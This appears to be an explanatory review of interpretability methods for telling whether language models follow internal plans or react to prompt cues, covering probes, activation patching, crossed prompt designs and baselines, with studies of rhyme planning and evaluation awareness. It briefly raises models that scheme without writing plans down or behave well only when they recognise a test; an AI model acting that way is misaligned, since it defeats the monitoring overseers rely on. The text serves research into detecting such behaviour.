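# How to tell whether a language model is following an internal plan or reacting to cues in its input

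## What counts as an internal plan, and how a cue can pass for one

A language model writes text one token at a time; a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the text with that token added becomes the input for the next step. This procedure doesn't require the model to choose a later word before reaching it. Yet models produce rhymes and working code, which raises the question of whether they represent some of the later text internally before writing it.

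An internal plan is a representation that forms before an output appears, stands for that output or for a decision about it, and helps to produce both the output and the steps towards it. The first evidence for a plan usually comes from a classifier that researchers train on the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, to predict what the model will write several words later. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers may hold a plan, or they may only carry an input cue, which is any feature of the prompt or of the text so far (a word, a format, a role, an instruction) that correlates with the behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that AI safety researchers care about the difference because a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme (work towards a hidden goal) without alerting the people who monitor its text.

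### Activations, and four ways to examine them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation, while Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers. An operation called attention moves information between positions, but only from earlier positions to later ones. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's activation at the last position.

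Rhyme is a convenient test because the first line of a couplet restricts the last word of the second. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked models to complete couplets such as one that opens "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. A good second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." If the model plans, then "night", or at least its sound, should be present in the activations at the line break, before any of the second line is written, and should influence the words that follow. If the model does not plan, it can write "and hoped that dawn would end the" based on grammar and topic, and find a rhyme only at the last word. We can't tell the two cases apart from the finished line. A model with a plan could have chosen "dawn" to lead to "night", but a model without one could have written "dawn" because it suits a frightened character, and then "night"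 because it fitted both the sense and the rhyme.

Researchers examine a model's internals mainly through probing, patching, steering and ablation. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from activations. Ma and Rui's probe takes the activation *h* at one layer and position and computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), a probability for each possible final word. They fitted the matrix *W* and the vector *b* on 1,000 couplets and held out 200 for scoring. Probing only reads activations, whereas patching, steering and ablation change the computation while the model runs.

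Activation patching needs a counterfactual prompt, which is a copy of the prompt with one thing changed, such as "fear" in place of "fright". Researchers run the model on both prompts, copy one activation from the "fear" run into the same place in the "fright" run, and see whether the second line now ends on a word like "appear". Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. For rhymes, a natural choice is the average activation over prompts with one rhyme minus the average over prompts with another. Ablation removes or neutralises part of the model's computation to see whether the behaviour depends on it. The target is often a feature, which is a direction in activation space, extracted from the model by an auxiliary network, that becomes active for one concept, such as the word "night".

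### Why a correct prediction settles little

A trained model is a fixed function, so the prompt *x* determines the activation *h* = *f*(*x*). The prompt therefore carries at least as much information about a later output *y* as *h* does. This is written *I*(*h*; *y*) ≤ *I*(*x*; *y*), where *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A plan, then, contains no information that the prompt lacked. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) accepts this and restates the aim as finding out how the model represents and organises the information it received, and whether it uses the result. For example, anyone who sees "fright" can guess that the next line may end in "night", "light" or "sight". That guess doesn't show whether the model has computed these possible endings by the line break, or whether the second line depends on them.

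Hanna and Ameisen use the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on to show that a model's later output can be predictable without planning. A probe on its activations could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the task requires no planning, because each number follows from the one before it and no step prepares for a later one. A model that prints the same token forever is an even simpler example. Hanna and Ameisen add that a probe can recover information the model never uses, as earlier work on probes established.

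Some papers use "plan" more loosely. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses the computation that precedes the first output token into a short code and measures how much information the code carries about later tokens. On strings from an artificial grammar, the information is mainly about the next few tokens, which the paper calls a short-horizon plan. On path-finding tasks, it extends further ahead. This is a useful measure of what the activations contain, but the even-number model would also score well on it, so these horizons can't be compared directly with results from interventions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story writing, keeps the two kinds of evidence separate by reporting how well future events can be decoded and, separately, how steering changes the events in the story.

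### Three working definitions

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have a representation of a word or concept that causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause the model to write a context that accommodates the word (backward planning). They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. But the model would almost certainly have written "is" next anyway, so the second condition isn't met. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the article depends on the noun. If the representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an" instead of "a", both conditions are met. Hanna and Ameisen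 report that this happens in the larger Qwen-3 models they examined, which have up to 14 billion parameters.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning by two properties that a partly automatic procedure can test for. A feature is a future-token encoding if multiplying its direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores places some future token among the top-scoring ones. It has precursor influence if subtracting a multiple of that direction from the activations and letting the model write on changes the token under examination, changes at least one token between it and the future token, and makes the future token disappear. A feature with both properties counts as planning. A feature that encodes the future token but affects the output only at the position just before that token counts as improvisation.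 In one example, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing a feature for "1" before the model wrote the comma that leads to the sorting rule made it close the bracket instead, without ever writing the "1".

Nainani and colleagues state that their method relies on several assumptions, including that a feature which raises a token's score is "about" that token, that a plan always affects the words in between, and that subtracting a feature suppresses its concept. If any of these is false, the method can miss a plan. For example, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme partly through separate features for the vowel and the closing consonant. A plan to end on some word in "-ight" might put no particular word among the top scores, and the method would miss it. Nainani and colleagues also have a category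 for cases they decline to judge, which covers future tokens that already appear in the prompt, where the feature may reflect the earlier appearance, and suppressions that reduce the output to nonsense.

Ma and Rui ask where a plan is located in a model. They call a representation planning-compatible when a probe can decode the coming rhyme word from one position substantially better than from others. A causally active planning site is a layer and position where swapping in the activation from a run with a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme.

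| Definition | The later word | The words before it | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Its representation must cause it | Must come to suit it | Little, but "suits" is hard to measure |
| Nainani and colleagues | Must vanish under suppression | Must change, in any way | Damaged output, unless someone screens it out |
| Ma and Rui, active site | Must move to the other rhyme | No requirement | A copy of the cue that the model still uses |

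Taken literally, Ma and Rui's stricter notion would also count an effect at the word "fright" itself as planning. Swapping the activation at "fright" in an early layer is nearly the same as typing a different word into the prompt, so the rhyme changes. Ma and Rui do not call that planning; they describe a model whose rhyme depends only on that position as conditioning on the rhyme word. Their argument therefore depends mostly on where the swap is made. An effect at the line break is interesting because the line break is not a rhyme word, so the model's computation must have put the information that fixes the rhyme there. Even then, the swap shows only that the rhyme sound is in use at the line break. The model may have picked "night", or it may have carried the requirement "rhyme with fright" forward one or two tokens.

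Hanna and Ameisen's definition is the closest of the three to the ordinary sense of planning, because only it requires that the steps serve the goal. A result can meet either of the other definitions without meeting this one.

### How a cue can pass for a plan

The simplest mistake comes from the probe itself. The activation at "fright" encodes the word "fright", and a probe trained on enough couplets can learn that "fright" tends to bring "night". Its success then shows an association in the probe's own weights. Sion met this problem in a study that used symbolic mazes to test whether a model represents the path it does not choose. The original target was the state at the end of that path. An audit of 300 pilot mazes found that the target always coincided with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a method that did not represent paths at all could have succeeded by finding the smallest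 number. Sion removed the target from the main analysis before measuring any activations.

A powerful probe can even solve the task itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested for this by training probes of one, two and four layers to predict the coming moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a navigation task. The two-layer probe predicted the next move correctly 66.49 per cent of the time from activations recorded after the model's written reasoning. A two-layer probe also predicted a full sequence of five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing among four moves. The four-layer probe did not do consistently better. The reasoning is that more capacity should have helped if the probe were doing the navigating.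 This is some evidence that it was not, but a larger probe can also do worse because it overfits its training data, and comparing probe sizes would not reveal a cue simple enough for a one-layer probe to use.

A probe may correctly decode the rhyme at the line break even if no later computation uses that information. Attention at the line break gathers content from the words before it, and "fright" is the nearest content word, so its sound may end up in that activation anyway. Ma and Rui raise this objection, which they call passive attention accumulation, against their own probing results. Their swaps supported it, since the line break held decodable rhyme information in the largest model of each of the three families they tested, but changing that information redirected the rhyme only in Google's Gemma-3-27B.

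In the other models, attention can retrieve the rhyme sound directly from "fright" when the model is about to write the last word of the second line. The couplet rhymes, and changing "fright" changes the rhyme, but no goal shaped the words in between. Detecting this requires an intervention at some position between the cue and the rhyme, because counting successful rhymes or changing only "fright" can't distinguish it from planning.

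A subtler alternative to planning is that the features most useful for a model's current prediction also happen to be the ones most useful later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this breadcrumbs and distinguishes it from pre-caching, in which the model computes features that are of no use now but will be later. Training can produce either, because the error at a later position *j* sends a correction signal back through attention to the computation at an earlier position *i*. The full signal is the sum of the terms ∇<sub>θ<sub>i</sub></sub> ℓ<sub>j</sub> over all pairs with *i* ≤ *j*, where ℓ<sub>j</sub> is the error at position *j* and θ<sub>i</sub> is the weights as the model applies them at position *i*. Terms with *i* = *j* reward a good prediction now, while those with *i* < *j* reward preparation. Wu and colleagues remove the preparation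 terms, a method they call myopic training, and measure how much worse the model becomes.

Myopic training sharply raised the error on an artificial task that a small transformer can do well only by computing values in advance. In one setting, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. On ordinary English, with the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, myopic training raised the loss only from 3.28 to 3.40, while a model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. So GPT-2 relied heavily on its past computations, and they remained nearly as useful when nothing in training rewarded preparation. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the behaviour of small models. They also found that pre-caching increased with model size in the Pythia family of research models,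 up to 2.8 billion parameters, although those runs started from checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another way that features resembling a plan can arise without planning. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds because it helps at one position will also appear at others where it doesn't help. They call this circuit sharing. They also tested the link between pre-caching and predictability in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they compared the effect of removing it on the next token with the effect on all later predictions, then measured how much a linear predictor of tokens up to five places ahead relied on it. Features that mattered mostly for later predictions contributed less to the predictor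 than features that mattered for the next token. Rofin and colleagues read this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Pre-caching can still improve the text even if it isn't what makes later tokens decodable. In their tiny models of children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29.

These findings weaken the inference from a successful probe to a plan. They are weaker evidence against planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, because the definitions differ. For Wu and colleagues, deliberate preparation consists of features that are irrelevant to the present token. A representation of "accountant" that makes the model write "an" is useful immediately, so it would look like a breadcrumb on their test even though it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. When Rofin and colleagues write that look-ahead does not arise from implicit planning, they use "planning" to mean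 pre-caching.

An intervention can also change the output simply by damaging the model's computation. If researchers overwrite an activation with something that never occurs in normal use, the second line may become garbled and lose the expected word "night", whether or not the activation encoded a plan. Losing "night" is therefore weak evidence of a plan. The appearance of a particular different rhyme is much stronger evidence, because random damage is unlikely to produce it. When Ma and Rui substituted a vector of zeros, or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the alternative rhyme almost never appeared.

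### What a study can claim

Sion separates three claims that people often conflate when they use the word "planning". The content claim is that the activations before the output contain information about a possible future. The computation claim is that the model constructed or organised that information by some process of its own. The guidance claim is that the information helps cause what the model does. In the couplet, content means that "night" or its sound is present in the activations at the line break. Computation would mean, for instance, that the model compared several rhymes that could end a sensible line rather than retrieving a stock pairing of "fright" and "night". Guidance means that the second line would have been different without that information.

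None of these claims implies the next, so each needs its own experiment. A sound that attention has copied to the line break can guide the output even though the model constructed nothing, and a rhyme the model did compute might go unused. To test content, Sion proposes changing the future in question while holding the model's choice and other properties as fixed as possible, and comparing the probe with predictors given only the prompt or only the choice. To test computation, the experimenter varies how much search the task requires and looks for matching changes inside the model. To test guidance, the experimenter alters the candidate representation and checks for the predicted effect. Sion presents the scheme as an unvalidated proposal, and the maze experiments address only content.

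Two of Sion's cautions apply to every study of this kind. First, a measurement taken before the first output token may still come after the model has settled on an answer, because the commitment may already lie in earlier layers or positions. Second, a failed probe shows only that this probe did not find a plan in those data, and the model may still have one.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead sort evidence by the claims it can support. They consider research on deception, scheming and other failures that people describe in human terms, and distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often a behaviour occurs under a given setting and evaluator. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect downstream, such as misleading people who rely on the output. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour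 happens, and requires both interventions and tests of alternative explanations. Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen-3 14B ends about 60 per cent of couplets on a true rhyme is behavioural evidence. A swap at the line break that changes the rhyme belongs to the causal level.

The two schemes overlap less than their vocabulary suggests. Gupta and colleagues use "functional" to describe consequences in the world, whereas Sion's "guidance" concerns whether a representation has a function inside the model. Probe accuracy, the most common result in this field, is evidence about content, but on its own it doesn't establish a downstream effect or a cause, and Gupta and colleagues call it insufficient for causal claims. Causal evidence isn't always evidence for a plan either, because on their account the cause may be an internal mechanism, a training signal or a condition in the prompt. If a study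 removes a role-play instruction and the false statements stop, that is good causal evidence that the model was responding to a cue.

Gupta and colleagues insist that the level required depends on the use, and that the levels are not a ladder. A behavioural finding can be enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating further. They reserve the causal level for safety cases that have to hold when conditions change. In those cases the difference between a plan and a cue matters, because a detector that relies on a cue works only as long as the cue and the behaviour occur together.

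## Writing prompts in which the cue and the internal state come apart

If a cue and an internal state always occur together in the data, a probe's score can't show which one the probe uses. Researchers therefore write some prompts that contain the cue without the state, and others in which the state should arise without the cue. A crossed (or factorial) design combines each value of one property with each value of the other, so two properties with two values each make four groups of prompts, or cells.

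Several studies from 2026 apply this idea to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A plan to behave well only during tests would depend on this recognition, though the recognition isn't itself a plan. Much of the evidence for evaluation awareness comes from probes, but test prompts tend to look different from ordinary users' prompts, so a probe could separate the two by layout alone.

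### Finding the cues

The first step is to list everything that distinguishes the two classes of prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked models whether a prompt was a test and why they thought so. They sorted the explanations into task formatting (such as multiple-choice options), synthetic inputs (such as mock websites), memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. Formatting and synthetic inputs made up over 90 per cent of the reasons given by models under 5 billion parameters, and about 60 per cent of those given by models of around 12 billion. They warn that a model's written reasons may not match its computation. The four categories are still a useful guide to what an experiment should vary, and it should also vary the prompts' length, topic, tone and source dataset.

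Ruling out one or two cues isn't enough. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a probe for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on stages_oversight, a public set of 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.816, while prompt length alone reached 0.584 and a count of special characters reached 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than exploiting spurious correlations.

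Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, later trained a classifier on only the words in each prompt, and it scored 0.993 on held-out prompts from the same set. Words like "choice" and "choices" indicated testing, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Noël notes that comparing this classifier with the probe isn't fair, because only the classifier learned from the set's own labels. Still, the score shows that two classes of prompts can have similar lengths and punctuation but differ almost completely in vocabulary.

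### Four cells for one model

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the context and format of prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct independently. The context is either a test or a request for help, and the format is either a rigid template or free text. The benchmark evaluation prompts are questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The casual deployment prompts are opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot.

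The other two cells reverse the usual pairing of format and context. For benchmark deployment, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, first sorted ShareGPT messages by whether they could be turned into test questions, and Devbunova kept only the suitable ones. This selection favours requests that already resembled test questions. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the remaining messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, with instructions to keep the original request and not to mention an evaluation. For casual evaluation, Devbunova took the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations.

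Length was an obvious cue to remove, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova divided the range of benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew as many ShareGPT messages from each bin as it had benchmark questions. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind, with similar lengths. The matching covers only these two cells; the rewritten messages are slightly longer, and the MuTual lines are shorter.

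Rewriting a prompt can also introduce new cues. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer to the question it had just written. The probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95 per cent afterwards. The answers had hidden part of the effect of format, but an unintended cue could also create an effect that isn't there. Some unintended differences can't be found by reading the prompts. During Noël's project, a data file with the wrong line endings changed how the models split prompts into tokens, which reversed the sign of a main result. Noël's code now checks that the task text is identical byte for byte across conditions.

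Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark evaluation and casual deployment prompts, as earlier studies had done, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four cells, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table lists the scores that two ideal probes would get and, below them, the percentage of prompts that each trained probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

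| Probe | Benchmark evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, uses only format | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ideal, uses only context | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard training | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Training on all four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The two ideal probes give the same answers in the cells used to train the standard probe, so they can be distinguished only in the other two cells. There they give opposite answers, and the standard probe's scores stay within 5.5 percentage points of the format-only scores in both. The result is almost the same at every layer Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in academic prose without a template, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it responds to the template rather than to formal language in general.

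These results don't show that Llama-3.1-8B lacks a representation of being tested. Format and context were perfectly correlated in the standard training data, and format was easy to detect, so the probe could separate the examples by format alone. Devbunova makes the same point, and takes the second probe's success as evidence that the model contains a signal for context.

### Whether the second probe learned context or source

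All the casual evaluation prompts come from MuTual, so a probe that had only learned to recognise that dataset would produce the same bottom row. Devbunova tested the second probe on a random fifth of the pooled prompts, so its training and test data both included MuTual lines. Length could also help it, since the MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages. In the benchmark cells, the deployment prompts are the ones DeepSeek-V3 wrote, and the probe could identify them by traces of that model's phrasing.

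The probe's perfect score is a reason for doubt, because the opening line of a dialogue, without the rest of the exercise, may contain no sign of a test for the activation to encode. Llama-3.1-8B may have memorised MuTual and recognised its lines as test material. Otherwise, the probe must have used a property of the lines, such as their length or conversational style. Devbunova describes this cell as an approximation of the original task.

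Devbunova's additional experiments include a test on something close to a held-out source. AdvBench and HarmBench are safety tests made up of harmful requests, mostly in free text, so they belong with casual evaluation. The second probe classified none of the 920 requests as evaluation. Devbunova concludes that such probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors, but the result is also evidence against the claim that the probe learned context. The model may not recognise a harmful request as a test, in which case the probe could be right about the model's state even though its classification doesn't match the dataset's label. But if the probe is right about the model's state, we would still need to explain why the model takes a stray line of dialogue for a test every time.

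Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. In Google's Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, they found a feature whose apparent link to evaluation came entirely from the prompts taken from MuTual. Its average activation was 23.1 on evaluation prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. Among the evaluation prompts, however, it averaged 44.6 on MuTual lines and only 1.6 on real benchmark questions, which is below the 2.7 on deployment messages in benchmark format. The highest average, 46.6, was on deployment messages in academic prose.

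Two additions would show whether the second probe depends on its sources. The first is two new sets of free-text prompts of similar length, one of evaluation prompts from a dataset other than MuTual and one of everyday dialogue from a corpus that nobody uses as a test. A probe for context should classify only the evaluation prompts as evaluation, while a probe for dialogue style would classify only the everyday dialogue that way. The second addition is a set of MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions that DeepSeek-V3 has rewritten as casual messages, so that benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages each appear in both formats. DeepSeek-V3 should also paraphrase the prompts that keep their format, so that its style appears in every combination of source and format.

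Even then, every evaluation prompt would come from a benchmark and every deployment prompt from a chat log. Separating the context from the prompt's source requires putting the same task in both contexts and stating the context in the surrounding text.

### Matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 minimal pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one contains wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, Heidari and colleagues subtracted the evaluator prompt's activation from the real-user prompt's activation, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the average to length 1 to get a direction. A new prompt's score is the projection of its last-token activation onto this direction.

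The direction was built without any benchmarks or chat logs, so it can't encode their quirks the way a probe trained on them can. Heidari and colleagues tested it on six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, using prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. In at least one layer of every model, the direction separated MASK prompts from WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

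The test data also has the source confound, since MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. Matching removes many such features, but it can't remove those that belong to the contrasting words themselves. For example, "AI evaluator" is more technical than "real user", so the direction may partly encode technical vocabulary, and it could then separate the two datasets if they differ in that vocabulary.

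One of their results is hard to reconcile with a pure evaluation direction. For the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, they also averaged the score over all the tokens in a prompt. In the middle layers, this gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK and WildChat, meaning that the direction separated the two sets but usually ranked them the wrong way round. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the benchmarks used to set the decision threshold, the ranking was correct. A direction that represented evaluation should put all three benchmarks on the same side.

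Heidari and colleagues also tested random directions, which scored about 0.5 on average. Any random direction is as likely as its reverse, so symmetry alone would produce that average, and the spread of the scores matters more. Noël used a stricter control on directions that Manek had published for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek had built them from 204 questions about being tested, each with two opposite answers. Noël kept the questions, randomly swapped which answer counted as "testing", rebuilt the direction, picked the best layer in the usual way and measured how far the AUROC at that layer was from 0.5. The distances for the scrambled directions averaged between 70 and 116 per cent of the published ones, depending on the model and the prompt layout.

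### How much depends on the wording

Testing a single pair of framings also can't show whether another pair would give the same result. Noël wrote six framings that tell a model it is being evaluated and six that tell it it is in ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second six on identical tasks. This produced 36 directions for each of ten models, which ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. If the directions all captured a single internal representation of being tested, they should point roughly the same way.

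Two directions from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Directions from different framings had a similarity of 0.37. About 27 per cent of the variation in direction was common to all the framings, and most of the rest was specific to either the evaluation or the deployment wording. The common part is the best candidate for a general representation of evaluation, although it could also contain cues that all the framings share.

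Prompt wording can reverse a conclusion about model size. One evaluation framing told the models that an oversight team was watching the session. When Noël contrasted it with a framing about an agent halfway through a job, probe scores rose with size across the four Qwen2.5 models (correlation +0.94). When the contrast was a private everyday chat, the correlation was −0.82. Chaudhary et al. and Manek had reported opposite trends, and both values fall within the range of Noël's 36 results.

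Adding more test questions doesn't solve this problem, as a formula for the reliability *R* of a comparison between models makes clear:

*R* = σ<sub>m</sub>² / (σ<sub>m</sub>² + σ<sub>mw</sub>²/*k* + σ<sub>mi</sub>²/*n* + σ<sub>res</sub>²/*kn*)

Here *k* is the number of framing pairs and *n* is the number of blocks of test questions. The term σ<sub>m</sub>² is the variance from stable differences between models, σ<sub>mw</sub>² is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, σ<sub>mi</sub>² is the variance from models responding differently to different questions, and σ<sub>res</sub>² is the remaining variance. With one framing pair and one block, *R* was 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

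A conventional standard for *R* is 0.80. Noël estimates that reaching it would take about nine framing pairs if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, but that no number of pairs would be enough given the variance measured in the Qwen2.5 models. These estimates rest on four models from one family. The same analysis of Qwen3 and OLMo-2 models gave different values of *R*, all well below 0.80. Noël's argument concerns comparisons between models and doesn't show that any given model lacks a representation of being tested.

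### What survived the controls

Nayan and colleagues ran the broadest set of checks, on 37 open-weight models. They first asked the models directly whether chat transcripts came from evaluations, and the best AUROC was 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, the best was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it also labeled nearly all the deployment messages written in benchmark format as evaluations. Most of these models therefore relied heavily on format in their answers.

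Probes did somewhat better. Nayan and colleagues built directions from separate contrastive prompts and applied them to Devbunova's data in ten Gemma models. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer, but only 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over layers. These probes weren't trained on MuTual, so they can't have learned to recognise it, and their scores are far below the near-perfect separation that Devbunova's second probe achieved. A weak signal does survive the change of format, but its size is uncertain because picking the best of 25 or more layers inflates the score and the test still includes the MuTual lines.

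Nayan and colleagues make the stronger claim that altering the prompts in stages_oversight disrupts Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers but not its internal representation. The alterations reduced the accuracy of the model's answers from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the alterations in this test added the same instructions before or after every prompt and left the question unchanged, so the words that let Noël's classifier separate the two classes were still there. A probe that relied on those words would have done equally well.

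All of these studies label prompts by their source or stated framing, and neither shows whether the model recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to label each prompt by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. With a system prompt describing it as a model with this habit, it used the symbol on 99.7 per cent of MMLU questions, 5 per cent of HarmBench requests and 14.8 per cent of WildChat messages. Adding a statement to the system prompt that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3 per cent. These results give some support to the idea that a model can fail to recognise harmful requests as tests, although Llama-3.1-8B may behave differently.

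Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten linear probes, including the direction from the 16 matched pairs, could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. None did so reliably. The symbol is an imperfect label, because the training examples paired it with benchmark questions and left it out of WildChat answers. It may therefore partly reflect which source a prompt came from. The researchers also built the probes on the original model but applied them to the retrained one, whose activations may have shifted.

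## Comparing a probe with what the prompt alone predicts

Crossed prompts require new data. With an existing dataset, researchers can instead train a second predictor, called a text-only baseline, on the prompt's text or simple features of it, without any activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score can be explained without a plan. If the probe does better, how to interpret the gap depends on how good the baseline was, and published baselines range from a single number to a neural network.

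### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The weakest check, which doesn't use the text, is to shuffle the labels among the prompts and repeat the whole procedure. This should bring the AUROC down to about 0.5. A higher score points to a fault, such as the same prompt appearing in the training and test data, or reporting only the best score from many layers. As with random directions, the spread of the scores matters as well as their average, so Noël judges each control by its own spread. A probe that relies on a cue will easily pass this check, because shuffling also breaks the link between the cue and the label.

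Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made the check harder by giving the random labels a pattern that a probe could learn. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from an older language model called ELMo. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can learn this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as

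selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn meaningless labels almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which comes first. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

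In the rhyming couplets, a control task could always pair first lines ending in "fright" with an arbitrary word such as "garden", and those ending in "fear" with another. If a probe learned these pairs as easily as the real rhymes, it would probably be storing associations with the first line's last word.

Later work questioned the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is a different kind of problem from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared,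 although another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. An activation that encodes which word it belongs to will help with any labelling of words, including a random one.

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting a plan. An activation may encode the prompt's length, for example, and if length predicts the behaviour, a probe that uses it will score well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, therefore goes too far, where plans are concerned, in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. Selectivity limits how much of the score memorisation can explain, but only a baseline that predicts the behaviour from the prompt's text can show how much cues might explain.

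### Prompt length

Prompt length is the simplest text baseline. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks and checked its first attempt at each against unit tests. About 40 per cent passed. A linear probe on the last prompt token, before the model had written any code, predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Using only the number of tokens in the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.657.

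To see how much the probe owed to length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line, *a<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>n*, to each of the 2,560 numbers *h<sub>j</sub>* in the activation, and trained a new probe on what remained after subtracting it:

*h<sub>j</sub>*′ = *h<sub>j</sub>* − (*a<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>n*)

The new probe scored 0.842. The subtraction removes only linear effects of length, but Di Cicco also trained three kinds of nonlinear model on length alone, and none scored above 0.657. Length therefore explains little of the probe's success on this model and these tasks.

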